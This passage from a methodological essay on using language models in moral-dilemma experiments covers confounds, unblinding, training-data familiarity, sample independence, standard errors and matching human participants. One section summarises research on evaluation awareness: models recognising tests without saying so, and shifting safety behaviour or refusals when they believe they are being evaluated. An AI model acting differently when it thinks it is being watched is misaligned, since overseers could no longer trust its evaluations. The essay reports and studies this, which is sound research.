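Gui and Toubia then asked the model whether the shopper would buy the product. They put a similar question to 1,000 Americans, excluding nine, and showed each participant all 40 products at random prices. People bought less as the price rose. The model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell, forming an inverted U, and this shape remained when they left out the price of zero.

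They blame an ambiguity in the prompt, which could be asking for either of two probabilities:

P(buy | price = *p*) and P(buy | do(price = *p*)).

The question of how often people buy a product at price *p* can mean two things. The first is how often they buy it when they happen to find it at that price. A high price might then mean an expensive shop, where the other brands cost more too. The second is how often they would buy it if someone set the price to *p* and changed nothing else. Experimenters want the second, but most of the text a model learns from describes the first. Gui and Toubia argue that a more capable model wouldn't remove the problem, because no single answer can be right for both questions.

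The study shows that the model links facts that the experiment should have kept apart. It doesn't prove that the imagined shop caused the inverted U, because the filled-in prices and the purchase decisions came from separate prompts.

Adding "trespassing" to a dilemma can change the person a model imagines, just as changing a price can change the shop it imagines. Researchers can detect this in the same way, by leaving blanks for the person's age, the warning signs or the chance that the person jumps clear. But a study of groceries can't show how large the problem is in moral dilemmas, and there is no reason to expect an inverted U there.

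Moral dilemmas differ from groceries because human participants have no real trolley to look at, so they fill in missing details too. Researchers should therefore ask people and models the same background questions. If both assume a teenager equally often, that assumption doesn't by itself create a difference between them. If the model assumes a teenager more often, the assumption may explain part of the difference in effects, rather than how the model weighs rule-breaking.

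It can be reasonable for a model to fill in details that a dilemma leaves out. When a user asks for advice about a trespasser on a track, a sensible adviser might consider that trespassers are often young. This inference is a problem only for a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of the trespassing.

### Why adding the missing facts helps only partly

Researchers can prevent some of these assumptions by stating the missing facts, but others may remain. If both versions give the person's age as 45, nobody has to guess it. When Dafoe and colleagues added details about trade, alliances and military strength to the nuclear scenario, beliefs about those subjects became more similar between the conditions, but participants still drew different conclusions about the country's region, wealth, religion and oil. In a study of support for welfare applicants with names such as Emily or Latoya,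 including a rating of the applicant's quality as a worker made most beliefs about her record similar across names. Participants still formed different beliefs about whether she had grown up poor.

Adding facts can cause a separate problem with models. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a brand competing with Coca-Cola at $8.26, their simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola at or below that price and never above it. Real shoppers often don't know the other price or don't care. Psychologists use the term "focalism" for giving too much weight to whatever is in view.

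More detail doesn't reliably make the predictions better either. In another test, Gui and Toubia gave the model increasingly detailed descriptions of real participants and measured the average gap between the predicted and actual shares of buyers. With 14 demographic facts, the gap was 22.5 percentage points. Adding a score for how easily each person spends money cut it to 9.7 points. Adding scores for other traits, such as risk aversion and environmental attitudes, widened the gap again, and with 30 facts it was 19.3 points.

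For a dilemma, this suggests running the placebo questions first, then stating only the facts for which the answers differ between versions. Stating the age in both versions makes it equally prominent in each, but respondents may then weigh age differently than they would have otherwise. The researcher can check for this by running both the treatment and the control with and without the stated age.

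Dafoe and colleagues had most success when they let chance decide the fact inside the story. In one story, an assassin shoots the president of a fragile democracy. If the bullet hits his head, the army takes over, and if it hits his shoulder, the democracy survives. Since luck decided the outcome, participants had less reason to infer anything else about the country, and most of their background beliefs differed much less between the two versions.

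The method is harder to use for the trespasser. A computer fault could cancel half of the day's permits at random, including this person's in the treatment but not in the control. That would balance the background between the two conditions, but it would also change the treatment, because someone who doesn't know that their permit is void has hardly broken a rule in the sense the researcher cared about.

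### Telling the model about the experiment

Researchers usually blind human participants by not telling them about the other conditions or the purpose of the study. Gui and Toubia propose unblinding the model in simulations. In their prompt, they told the model that the price was drawn at random between a stated minimum and maximum, and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the draw. A high price therefore can't be a sign that the shop is expensive.

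Unblinding, or disclosing the experiment's design in the prompt, reduced the prediction error in every model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still very large. Training the model on human answers helped far more. Models trained on three groups of products and tested on a fourth had an error of 13.4 points when the training and test prompts were blinded, and 11.3 points when both disclosed the design.

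Unblinding improved the predictions, but the unblinded prompt made two other changes besides disclosing the random assignment. It changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, and it gave the range of prices, whose midpoint is the regular price, so the model could tell whether a product was cheap or expensive. Either change might have improved the predictions on its own. A third condition, with the expert role and the regular price but no mention of the experiment, would show how much the disclosure itself contributes.

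Whatever produced the gain, unblinding makes sense when researchers use a model to predict people's answers, because they can describe the experiment to the model without describing it to the people. Lin warns that even then, the description may alter the psychological process the model is supposed to simulate.

But when a study measures the model's own judgement, telling the model that half of the prompts mention trespassing and half don't can reveal that the study is about trespassing. The model may then correct for a bias or give the answer that looks fairest. Human participants do this too, and psychologists call the cues that reveal a study's purpose "demand characteristics".

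An instruction can remove the effect that researchers set out to measure. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents to grade answers labelled with the names of different language models, although one model had written them all. The agents gave higher grades to answers labelled with the names of more capable models. An instruction to grade fairly removed this bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. A researcher who had included that instruction from the start would have missed the bias in Claude Code's ordinary grading.

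To measure the model's own moral judgement, it is therefore better to leave the experimental design out of the prompt. The researcher can state the few facts that matter in the dilemma itself and put the placebo questions in separate conversations, as with a manipulation check.

### When a model recognises a test

Even a blinded model may infer that it is being tested. Human participants know they are in a study, and blinding hides only the study's design and purpose from them. A model gets no consent form, so it may treat a dilemma as either a test or a real request.

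*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute that show how hard it is to measure whether a model recognises an evaluation. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 12.5% of evaluations and Claude Opus 4.6 detected 45.5%. The rate of spontaneous remarks about being evaluated, however, fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Someone who read only the answers would have thought that recognition was declining. But the question itself could have suggested the idea, so the 45.5% figure doesn't show what the model had recognised before it was asked.

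A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it took a dilemma at face value. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as an evaluation in fewer than 5% of their reasoning texts in every condition. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of six open models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones with better than chance accuracy. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed a test.

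Recognising a test matters in an experiment on dilemmas if it changes the model's answer. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. The evidence on whether models act on this recognition is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which strengthening or weakening a model's internal signal of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. They also cite a study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested in open models' reasoning had at most small effects on their answers.

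The kind of test a model thinks it is taking also matters. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), researchers started a model's reasoning with the idea that the prompt was testing either its capabilities or its safety. The model refused less often when it thought the prompt was testing its capabilities.

Most of this research concerns harmful requests and standard benchmarks. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to moral dilemmas. The researchers gave AI characters a series of ethical scenarios. One sceptical character asked whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework" and later guessed that the evaluator was checking whether its advice changed between scenarios, which is close to guessing the design of an experiment. The researchers ran each scenario only once per character and kept each series in one conversation, where the suspicion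 grew. Starting a new conversation for each dilemma prevents that build-up.

A model's comments on a prompt's purpose don't establish how the prompt affects it, either. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the estimate would decide whether a bet paid for a good or a bad cause. In the summarised reasoning from one run, Claude Opus 4.6 described this as an attempt to manipulate the answer and resolved to ignore it. The estimate then fell from 54 million to 36 million, below the 40 million threshold for the good cause.

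Researchers can measure the effect of telling a model that it is being evaluated by making that notice a treatment. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) describes a design in which four open models answered the same moral questions twice, once without the notice and once with it. In an experiment on dilemmas, researchers could add the notice to half of the control prompts and half of the treatment prompts to see whether it changes the treatment effect or only the overall share of utilitarian answers.

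If one version of the dilemma looks more like a test than the other, the model's recognition of the test becomes a confound. Donnelly and colleagues found that 34.5% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers to a well-known exam benchmark mentioned facing a test question, compared with 7.5% of its answers in ordinary user conversations. A control dilemma taken from a textbook and a treatment dilemma written as a user's message could differ in the same way.

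### Answering the dilemma it has seen before

A model's answer may also depend on how familiar the dilemma's text is, which Lin lists among the threats to psychological research with models. If test items or close paraphrases appear in the training data, a model can reproduce the usual answer without responding to the changed detail. A prompt obviously relies on this familiarity when it names the trolley problem instead of describing it, but a full description can trigger the usual answer too.

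In *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) made a well-known case for similarity between models and people. They had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychological studies, and its ratings correlated at 0.95 with those of human participants.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, put 30 of those scenarios into a common format and wrote a second version of each that kept most of the words but altered the meaning, sometimes by changing a single letter. They randomly assigned American participants to the original or the changed versions, and 374 passed the attention check. Each participant rated how ethical the behaviour was, from −4 to 4. Four models rated both versions ten times: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 (70B) and Centaur, a version of Llama further trained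 on about 10 million human answers from psychological experiments.

| Model | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, changed wording | Correlation between the model's own two sets of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

Among people, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.54, because they responded to the new meaning. Some of the individual changes are striking:

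| Behaviour, original → changed | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner → its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |

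When the wording changed, people's average rating switched between ethical and unethical for eight of the 30 behaviours, while GPT-4o mini's never did. Ratings changed by an average of 2.20 points in people, 0.42 in GPT-4o mini and 1.25 in Centaur. If the change of wording is the treatment, the match between human and AI ratings in the control condition gave no information about the treatment effects.

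The correlations of 0.99 are less impressive than they look, even on the original wording. People rated every original behaviour either above 2.3 or below −1.9, so a program that gave 4 to all the good acts and −4 to all the bad ones would also have correlated with people at about 0.99. The original scenarios show that the models could tell clearly good acts from clearly bad ones, but not that they judge like people.

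Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from similar text rather than similar meaning. Their results fit that explanation but don't isolate the effect of familiarity, because the study had no comparison with scenarios the models had never seen. Some of the changed versions are also absurd, such as closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. A model might take that for a misprint and answer the sensible version, although the instructions warned that strange wording was not an error. For Llama and Centaur, the difference from people's 0.54 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, though other comparisons showed that they responded differently from people. All four models are now old, and Schröder and colleagues note that larger models make fewer mistakes with opposites and negations. The results are a reason to test newer models in the same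 way, but they don't show how those models perform.

### Writing new dilemmas that match

Familiarity is a confound when one condition uses a famous dilemma and the other a new one. Suppose a researcher compares the switch dilemma with a newly written case in which the bystander must use someone's body to save five others. A model may have been trained on thousands of discussions of the first and none of the second. The table uses invented figures to show what might happen if each kind of dilemma had a familiar and a new version.

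| Share of utilitarian answers | Death is a side effect | Death is the means | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous dilemmas | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| New dilemmas | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

Comparing the famous side-effect case with the new means case would give a difference of 30 points, and comparing the new side-effect case with the famous means case would give 50. Neither figure is the effect of the means/side-effect distinction within famous dilemmas or within new ones. A researcher with results for all four cases could report that the distinction matters in both kinds of dilemma, but much more in the ones the model probably knows.

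The researcher should write both dilemmas in the new row together, from one template. The template first lists the facts that might matter morally: how many people are at risk, how certain the deaths are, whether anyone consented, and who has to act. These stay the same as in the famous pair, while the setting, objects and phrasing change. For example, gas could be leaking towards five sleeping workers in a factory. In one version, a night guard can turn a valve that sends the gas to a room with one worker. In the other, the guard can block the pipe only by pushing a colleague against the opening. As in the footbridge dilemma, the second version also involves personal force, so a third version would be needed to separate the effect of force from that of using someone as a means.

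Human participants should then read both the new pair and the famous pair. If they find the gas leak less believable or the deaths less certain, the pairs differ in more than familiarity, and the researcher should revise the new one before any model answers it. Some participants may already know the trolley problem, so the researcher should ask at the end whether they do.

In separate conversations, the researcher can ask the model who will die under each choice and whether the case resembles a known problem. A model that replies "this is the footbridge dilemma" has recognised the structure despite the new setting. The experiment is still usable, but only the surface details of the pair are new. The researcher should also keep the dilemmas unpublished until the data are collected, and write new ones for later models, whose training data may include the published study.

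## How many independent observations does a model provide?

The number depends on the claim. If a researcher runs the footbridge dilemma a thousand times on one model, they have a thousand observations of how that model answers that dilemma, but only one observation of how it answers dilemmas in general and one of how language models answer the footbridge dilemma.

A thousand runs of a model all come from the same trained network, whereas a thousand human participants differ in upbringing, temperament and moral views, so their answers show how a population is divided. Lin accepts that runs in fresh conversations may be independent draws from the model's distribution of answers, but they aren't independent in the way people are. Researchers who treat runs as participants will overstate their sample size and report confidence intervals that are too narrow.

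Suppose that half of the people and half of a model's runs choose to push. If the researcher asks the same people again, most will probably repeat their answers, because the 50% reflects disagreement between people. But a new run of the model is independent of earlier runs and has a 50% chance of choosing to push.

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich lists this lack of independence as a limitation. It doesn't affect a claim about one model's answers to one prompt on one day, but it weakens broader claims.

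### An effect size of 12

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) mainly studied whether people can tell AI-written moral justifications from human ones. To collect these, they first gave 60 scenarios to 30 people and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Each respondent judged whether an action was appropriate and explained why. Some scenarios were impersonal (like the switch dilemma), some were personal (like the footbridge), and the rest had no moral stakes. People and both models approved of the action more often in impersonal dilemmas than in personal ones.

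| Respondents | *t* | Effect size (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.80 | 0.69 |
| text-davinci-002 | 10.05 | 2.23 |
| text-davinci-003 | 49.28 | 12.11 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. Garcia and colleagues interpret the *d* of 12.11 as an even greater sensitivity to how a scenario is framed.

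Comparing these figures requires knowing whose scores went into the standard deviation. The methods section describes 30 calls to each model per scenario and refers to them as 30 "agents". The models' tests have 29 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of agents, so the analysis evidently treated each agent as a participant. (The paper reports 30 for the human test, although 30 participants would also give 29.) But each human participant is the same person in all 60 scenarios, while an agent appears to be a collection of separate calls that share only a number.

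Agents of this kind differ from each other only by chance, and averaging over many scenarios removes most of the chance. Suppose that approval falls by 40 points between impersonal and personal scenarios, in people and in a model alike. (The figures in this example are invented.) If the standard deviation among people is 25 points, *d* is 40 / 25 = 1.6. The model gives its usual answer to each scenario in 98% of runs. Over 20 scenarios, the standard deviation of an agent's share is then

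√(0.98 × 0.02 / 20) = 0.031,

or 3.1 points, and *d* is about 13. With 80 scenarios of each kind the standard deviation would halve and *d* would be about 26, although the model would be exactly the same. People would go on differing from each other however many scenarios they answered.

The real agents must have been very uniform too. A difference between two shares can't exceed 100 percentage points, so a *d* of 12.11 means that the standard deviation was at most about 8 points. Garcia and colleagues suggest that training towards socially accepted answers reduced the diversity of the model's output. This reduction alone could produce a very large *d*.

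The two effect sizes therefore can't show that the model was 17 times as sensitive as people. Comparing the differences in percentage points avoids this problem, as does dividing both by the standard deviation among people, which gives 1.6 for both groups in the invented example. This doesn't affect the study's main results, or its finding that the models were no more utilitarian than people, because that finding compares shares of answers.

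### Why more runs stop helping

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a model's average score on a test, and the formula applies equally to dilemmas. For *J* dilemmas with *K* runs each, it is

SE = √(σ²_between / *J* + σ²_within / *JK*).

The between-dilemma variance measures how much the model's true share of utilitarian answers differs from one dilemma to the next. The within-dilemma variance measures how much individual answers to the same dilemma vary. More runs per dilemma shrink only the within-dilemma term.

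In another invented example, 12 dilemmas average 60% utilitarian answers, with a between-dilemma standard deviation of 0.3. The between-dilemma variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer with an average of 0.6 is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the variance within dilemmas is 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15.

| Runs per dilemma | Total answers | Standard error | Standard error if all answers were independent |
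|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 14.1 points | 14.1 points |
| 10 | 120 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 8.7 | 0.4 |

The standard error can't fall below √(0.09 / 12) = 0.087, however many times the researcher runs the model. With only 12 dilemmas, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.2 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 41% to 79%. An analyst who counted all 12,000 answers as independent would report an interval of 59% to 61%.

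*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a formula from survey research that expresses the loss as a sample size. The design effect is 1 + ρ(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of answers per dilemma and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between dilemmas. Here ρ is 0.09 / 0.24 = 0.375, and with 1,000 runs the design effect is about 376. Dividing 12,000 by 376 gives about 32, so the 12,000 answers provide about as much information as one answer to each of 32 different dilemmas.

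For a fixed number of requests, using more dilemmas is usually better than repeating the same ones. With 120 requests, the standard error is 4.5 points if 120 dilemmas are asked once each and 9.4 points if 12 dilemmas are asked ten times each.

Rewordings and translations of a dilemma count as the same dilemma. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as a single unit. In one of its measurements, counting every answer separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. On a mathematics test that repeats each problem in many languages, Miller found that the standard error for Anthropic's models was 1.9 times as large when the translations of a problem counted as a group.

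A researcher who only wants to describe the 12 dilemmas can correctly drop the between-dilemma term, which leaves an error of about 0.4 points with 1,000 runs per dilemma. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from NIST, the American standards agency, makes the same distinction for tests of ability. It uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

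The formula for the wider claim assumes that the dilemmas are a random sample from some larger population. But researchers pick famous cases or write their own, so even the larger standard error applies only to dilemmas that resemble the chosen ones.

### Each dilemma as its own control

An experiment is after a treatment effect, and there the researcher can do much better by giving every dilemma in both conditions. Some dilemmas draw many utilitarian answers whatever the condition, and subtracting the control share from the treatment share within each dilemma removes those differences. The standard error of the average effect becomes

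SE = √(σ²_effect / *J* + (σ²_treatment + σ²_control) / *JK*),

where σ²_effect is the variance of the treatment effect from dilemma to dilemma and the other two variances are those of single answers within a dilemma in each condition.

Suppose the standard deviation between dilemmas is 0.3 in each condition, and the shares in the two conditions correlate at 0.8. The variance of the effect is then

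0.09 + 0.09 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.036.

With the same 12 dilemmas in the control and the treatment, and very many runs, the standard error is √(0.036 / 12) = 0.055. With a different set of 12 dilemmas in each condition, it would have been √(0.18 / 12) = 0.122. For an effect of 20 points, the interval is 8 to 32 points in the paired design and −5 to 45 points in the unpaired one.

Miller recommends paired analysis for comparing two models on the same questions and calls the gain in precision "free", but the size of the gain depends on how strongly the two sets of scores correlate across questions. When a treatment raises the utilitarian share in some dilemmas and lowers it in others, the correlation drops and the study needs more dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues' contrast can't be paired, because each scenario is either personal or impersonal. A claim about personal dilemmas in general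 would have to treat the scenario as the unit of analysis.

Miller's formula for planning a study shows how runs and dilemmas trade off. With the variances above, and 0.15 within dilemmas in each condition, detecting a 10-point effect in 80% of studies at the usual 5% significance level would take:

| Runs per dilemma in each condition | Dilemmas needed | Total requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 264 | 528 |
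| 10 | 52 | 1,040 |
| 100 | 31 | 6,200 |
| No limit | 29 | |

Running each dilemma once takes the fewest requests, but someone has to write 264 dilemmas and check them with people. Running each dilemma 10 times reduces the number needed to 52, and running each 100 times reduces it to 31. More runs than that barely reduce it further.

The effect difference can also be paired if people and the model answered the same dilemmas. For each dilemma, the researcher subtracts the treatment effect in people from the treatment effect in the model. An experiment with 12 dilemmas yields 12 effect differences, whether it had 50 participants or 5,000, though more participants make each difference more precise.

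### What to sample for each claim

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) distinguishes the unit of observation, a single answer, from the unit of analysis, the level the conclusion is about. Analysing answers as if they were participants is "pseudoreplication", a term Lin takes from biology, where researchers have made the same mistake with repeated measurements of one animal.

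| The claim is about | The study must sample | One observation is |
|---|---|---|
| This model's answer to this prompt | Runs | One run |
| This model and this dilemma, however worded | Prompt variants | The effect under one wording |
| This model and dilemmas of this kind | Dilemmas | The effect in one dilemma |
| Language models in general | Models | The effect in one model |

A study often needs to generalise over dilemmas and wordings at the same time. Mixed-effects models, a type of regression, can do this. For a yes-or-no answer to dilemma *j* in wording *v*, one such model is

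log [P(yes) / P(no)] = α + β*T* + *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*T* + *w*ᵥ + *c*ᵥ*T*,

where *T* is 1 in the treatment and 0 in the control. The average treatment effect is β. The term *a*ⱼ allows dilemma *j* to draw more or fewer yes answers than average, and *b*ⱼ allows the treatment to work better or worse in that dilemma. The terms *w*ᵥ and *c*ᵥ do the same for wordings. They are called random terms because the regression treats the dilemmas and wordings in the study as a sample and estimates how much others would vary.

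Researchers sometimes include *a*ⱼ but leave out *b*ⱼ, which amounts to assuming that the treatment has the same effect in every dilemma. The standard error of β then keeps shrinking with every extra run, the mistake the random terms were meant to prevent.

Simpler methods can work as well. Lin notes that if every dilemma has the same number of runs, averaging the runs and analysing the averages is mathematically equivalent to a multilevel model. Another option is to resample the data many times, always keeping each dilemma's answers together, and see how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because the paraphrases of one question aren't independent.

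No method can estimate variation that the study didn't sample. If a model's average varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, a study of the 12 dilemmas with a single wording has a true standard error of √(0.09/12 + 0.01/1) = 0.132, but its data don't show the 0.01 of variance that comes from wording. With four wordings, the standard error falls to √(0.09/12 + 0.01/4) = 0.10.

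*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measures how much such omissions matter when models grade or label text. In two applications, on safety and on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that accounted for the choice of prompt and grading model. The paper also shows that the usual 95% intervals contain the true value less often as the number of items grows, because more data narrow the interval around an average that the choice of prompt or grader has shifted.

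In Messing's safety example, the wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of grading model contributed 44%. In dilemma studies that have a model classify free-text answers, the classifier is therefore one more thing to sample. Using three prompts and three graders cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three graders and eight repetitions of each combination cut it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the cost. Wording matters far more in some dilemmas, as GPT-4o's answers to the switch prompts show, so following Messing's advice to run a small pilot and see where the variance lies is safer than assuming these proportions.

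Models are the hardest thing to sample. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum for standard methods at about 50 groups, and reports that with 11 to 20 models, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. Lin doubts that any single cutoff is reliable and advises treating results from a few models as descriptions of those models. Messing treats models as fixed because researchers choose them deliberately and rarely want to generalise to a population of models.

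Models are also related to each other. All six models that Keshmirian and colleagues tested became more accepting of direct harm in groups. If each model had independently been equally likely to shift either way, all six would have shifted the same way 1 time in 32. But three of the six, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ, come from the same company. Counting companies instead of models leaves four observations, which would all match 1 time in 8.

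### Temperature and uniform answers

Garcia and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.7 so that the answers would vary about as much as people's. A higher temperature can make a model's answers to one prompt more varied, but it can't create lasting differences between runs. A person who refuses to push the man off the footbridge will probably object to other direct harms too. If a model refuses in one run, that doesn't make it more likely to refuse in a fresh conversation about another dilemma.

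Even at a high temperature, many models' answers hardly vary. Himmelreich used OpenAI's default temperature of 1.0 and gave o3-mini the switch dilemma in seven wordings, 100 times each. The model chose the utilitarian option in all 700 runs, whereas 81% of the people surveyed by Awad and colleagues chose it.

When all 100 runs agree, the usual formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) gives a standard error of zero, although the true rate of other answers could still be as high as about 3%. Log-odds are undefined at 0% and 100%, so the mixed-effects regression may fail, and a comparison in percentage points is safer. The small spread in the model's answers is also a poor basis for estimating how many human participants a study needs. Lin cites work by Bisbee and colleagues in which a standard formula, applied to model-generated statistics, gave only a fraction of the necessary number of participants.

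Some researchers set the temperature to zero to remove variation between runs, but this changes what they measure. At zero, a model always picks the most likely next word. If its answer is a single word, a 51% chance of "push" becomes 100% and a 49% chance becomes 0%. The hypothetical model described earlier, which chose to push in 70% of control runs and 90% of treatment runs, would push every time in both conditions, and its 20-point effect would disappear. In another model, a shift from 45% to 55% would become a 100-point effect.

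Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one of his examples, the chance of a given answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs cannot reduce that variance. Reading the probability of each answer directly is a better way to remove the noise, where the provider allows it and the model answers without reasoning first.

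A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Messing cites a study in which differences in computing infrastructure alone made accuracy vary between repetitions, with standard deviations of up to nine points. Whatever temperature researchers choose, they must use it in both conditions.

### Spreading the conditions over time

The date of a run can be a confound, as the drop in GPT-4o's yes answers over nine days shows. If Himmelreich had run the control on the first date and the treatment on the second, a treatment with no effect would have seemed to make the model much less utilitarian.

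Interleaving prevents this. An experiment with 12 dilemmas, four wordings and two conditions has 12 × 4 × 2 = 96 prompts. The researcher sends all 96 once in random order, each in a fresh conversation, then reshuffles them and sends them again until every prompt has enough runs. Any change in the provider's system then affects both conditions about equally. (People usually answer many dilemmas in one sitting, which the next section takes up.)

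It also helps to request a dated version of the model, because a general name such as "gpt-4o" can point to a newer version from one day to the next. Himmelreich used a dated version and still saw the drop, so he recommends saving the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI returns with each response. The fingerprint can change while the model's version stays the same. If it changes partway through the experiment, the researcher can calculate the treatment effect separately before and after the change. Lin recommends also saving the exact time, the settings and the complete raw responses, so that others can check how the researchers sorted the answers.

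Interleaving makes the comparison fair on a given day, but the effect may differ a month later. To detect such a change, the researcher has to repeat the whole interleaved experiment on several dates and report the effect for each. As with wordings, 20 runs per prompt on each of five dates are more informative than 100 runs per prompt on one date.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a check that compares two samples from the same model, so the true difference is zero. Researchers can apply this check to a dilemma experiment by running the control twice under two names, interleaved with everything else, and analysing one copy as if it were the treatment. If such analyses find a significant effect much more than 5% of the time, the standard errors are too small. Running the control again on a later date shows how far the model's answers have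 drifted.

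## How should the human participants be matched to the models?

People and models should answer under conditions as alike as possible, because a difference in procedure can create a gap between their answers that has nothing to do with moral judgement. The conditions can differ in population, language, instructions, response scale, the number and order of dilemmas in a session, exclusions, payment and date. Researchers can match some of these exactly, but others, such as religion and payment, have no counterpart in a model, so researchers have to choose these deliberately for the human participants and describe them.

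Which people to recruit depends on the claim being tested. A study of a hospital's chatbot might need doctors or patients, while a claim about people in general needs a broader sample. The choice may matter more for the difference between human and AI average ratings than for the difference between their treatment effects. In *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* (2015), American participants approved of intervening slightly more than Indian participants did (average ratings of 3.83 and 3.71). But nationality made no significant difference to how much approval fell from the switch dilemma to the footbridge dilemma.

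### Borrowing answers from earlier studies

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), by Elyas Barabadi and colleagues, used human answers from four earlier studies of Iranian bilinguals instead of recruiting new participants. The researchers gave 12 scenarios from those studies to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet and compared the models' answers with the human ones. The text gives the number of participants as 1,675, but the breakdown by study and sex adds up to 1,682.

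| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Iranians aged 18 to 48, mostly Muslim, two thirds women | ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Language | Persian, English or Arabic | Not reported |
| Sample | 254 to 610 participants per study | One answer per model and dilemma |
| Procedure | The original questionnaires | The same wording, options and scales, typed into the web interface |
| After a refusal | Not reported | A follow-up prompt asking for one of the options |

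The web interface shows what ordinary users see, but the researchers could not control settings such as temperature through it. Some of the models' answers came after the follow-up prompt, which put extra pressure on the models to choose. Reporting the first responses separately would have been better.

One of the earlier studies asked for a yes or no to the four dilemmas below. Both models said no to all of them:

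| Yes answers | Persian | English | Arabic | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man off the footbridge | 37% | 35% | 50% | No |
| Keep the money from a lost wallet | 14% | 17% | 14% | No |
| Lie on a résumé | 23% | 20% | 24% | No |
| Have lunch with the judge in your own court case | 35% | 48% | 26% | No |

Barabadi and colleagues list each model's single answer as 100%, which makes the models look more decided than the data can show. Suppose that a model answered exactly like the Persian group and said no to the four dilemmas in 63%, 86%, 77% and 65% of runs. It would still say no to all four

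0.63 × 0.86 × 0.77 × 0.65 = 27%

of the time, and two such models would both do so about 7% of the time. The eight identical answers are therefore only weak evidence that the models were stricter than the participants. Ten runs per dilemma would have made the evidence much stronger.

The main conclusion, that the models' answers depend on the situation and aren't uniformly utilitarian, needs less precision. Both models chose to take a hospital director's son off a ventilator to save five other patients, and to flip the switch in a trolley dilemma that also offered pushing and doing nothing. But they also gave answers that weren't utilitarian. They refused to push in the yes-or-no footbridge dilemma, and they rated torturing a kidnapper to find abducted children at 1 or 2 on a seven-point scale of morality.

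Barabadi and colleagues also reordered the options to check for position bias, but their table for these checks gives the rate at which newer versions of the models agreed with older ones: 82.4% for ChatGPT 4 and 5, and 70.6% for Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5. The results may therefore not carry over to later models, and the effect of option order remains unknown.

Researchers who borrow human data from an earlier study can't add a treatment that the study lacked, ask its participants what they assumed about the background, or replace a dilemma that appeared in the models' training text. They also can't collect the human and model answers at the same time. The human answers about the ventilator come from a study of Covid-19 dilemmas first posted in 2022, when the pandemic was a recent experience, and the models answered at least two years later.

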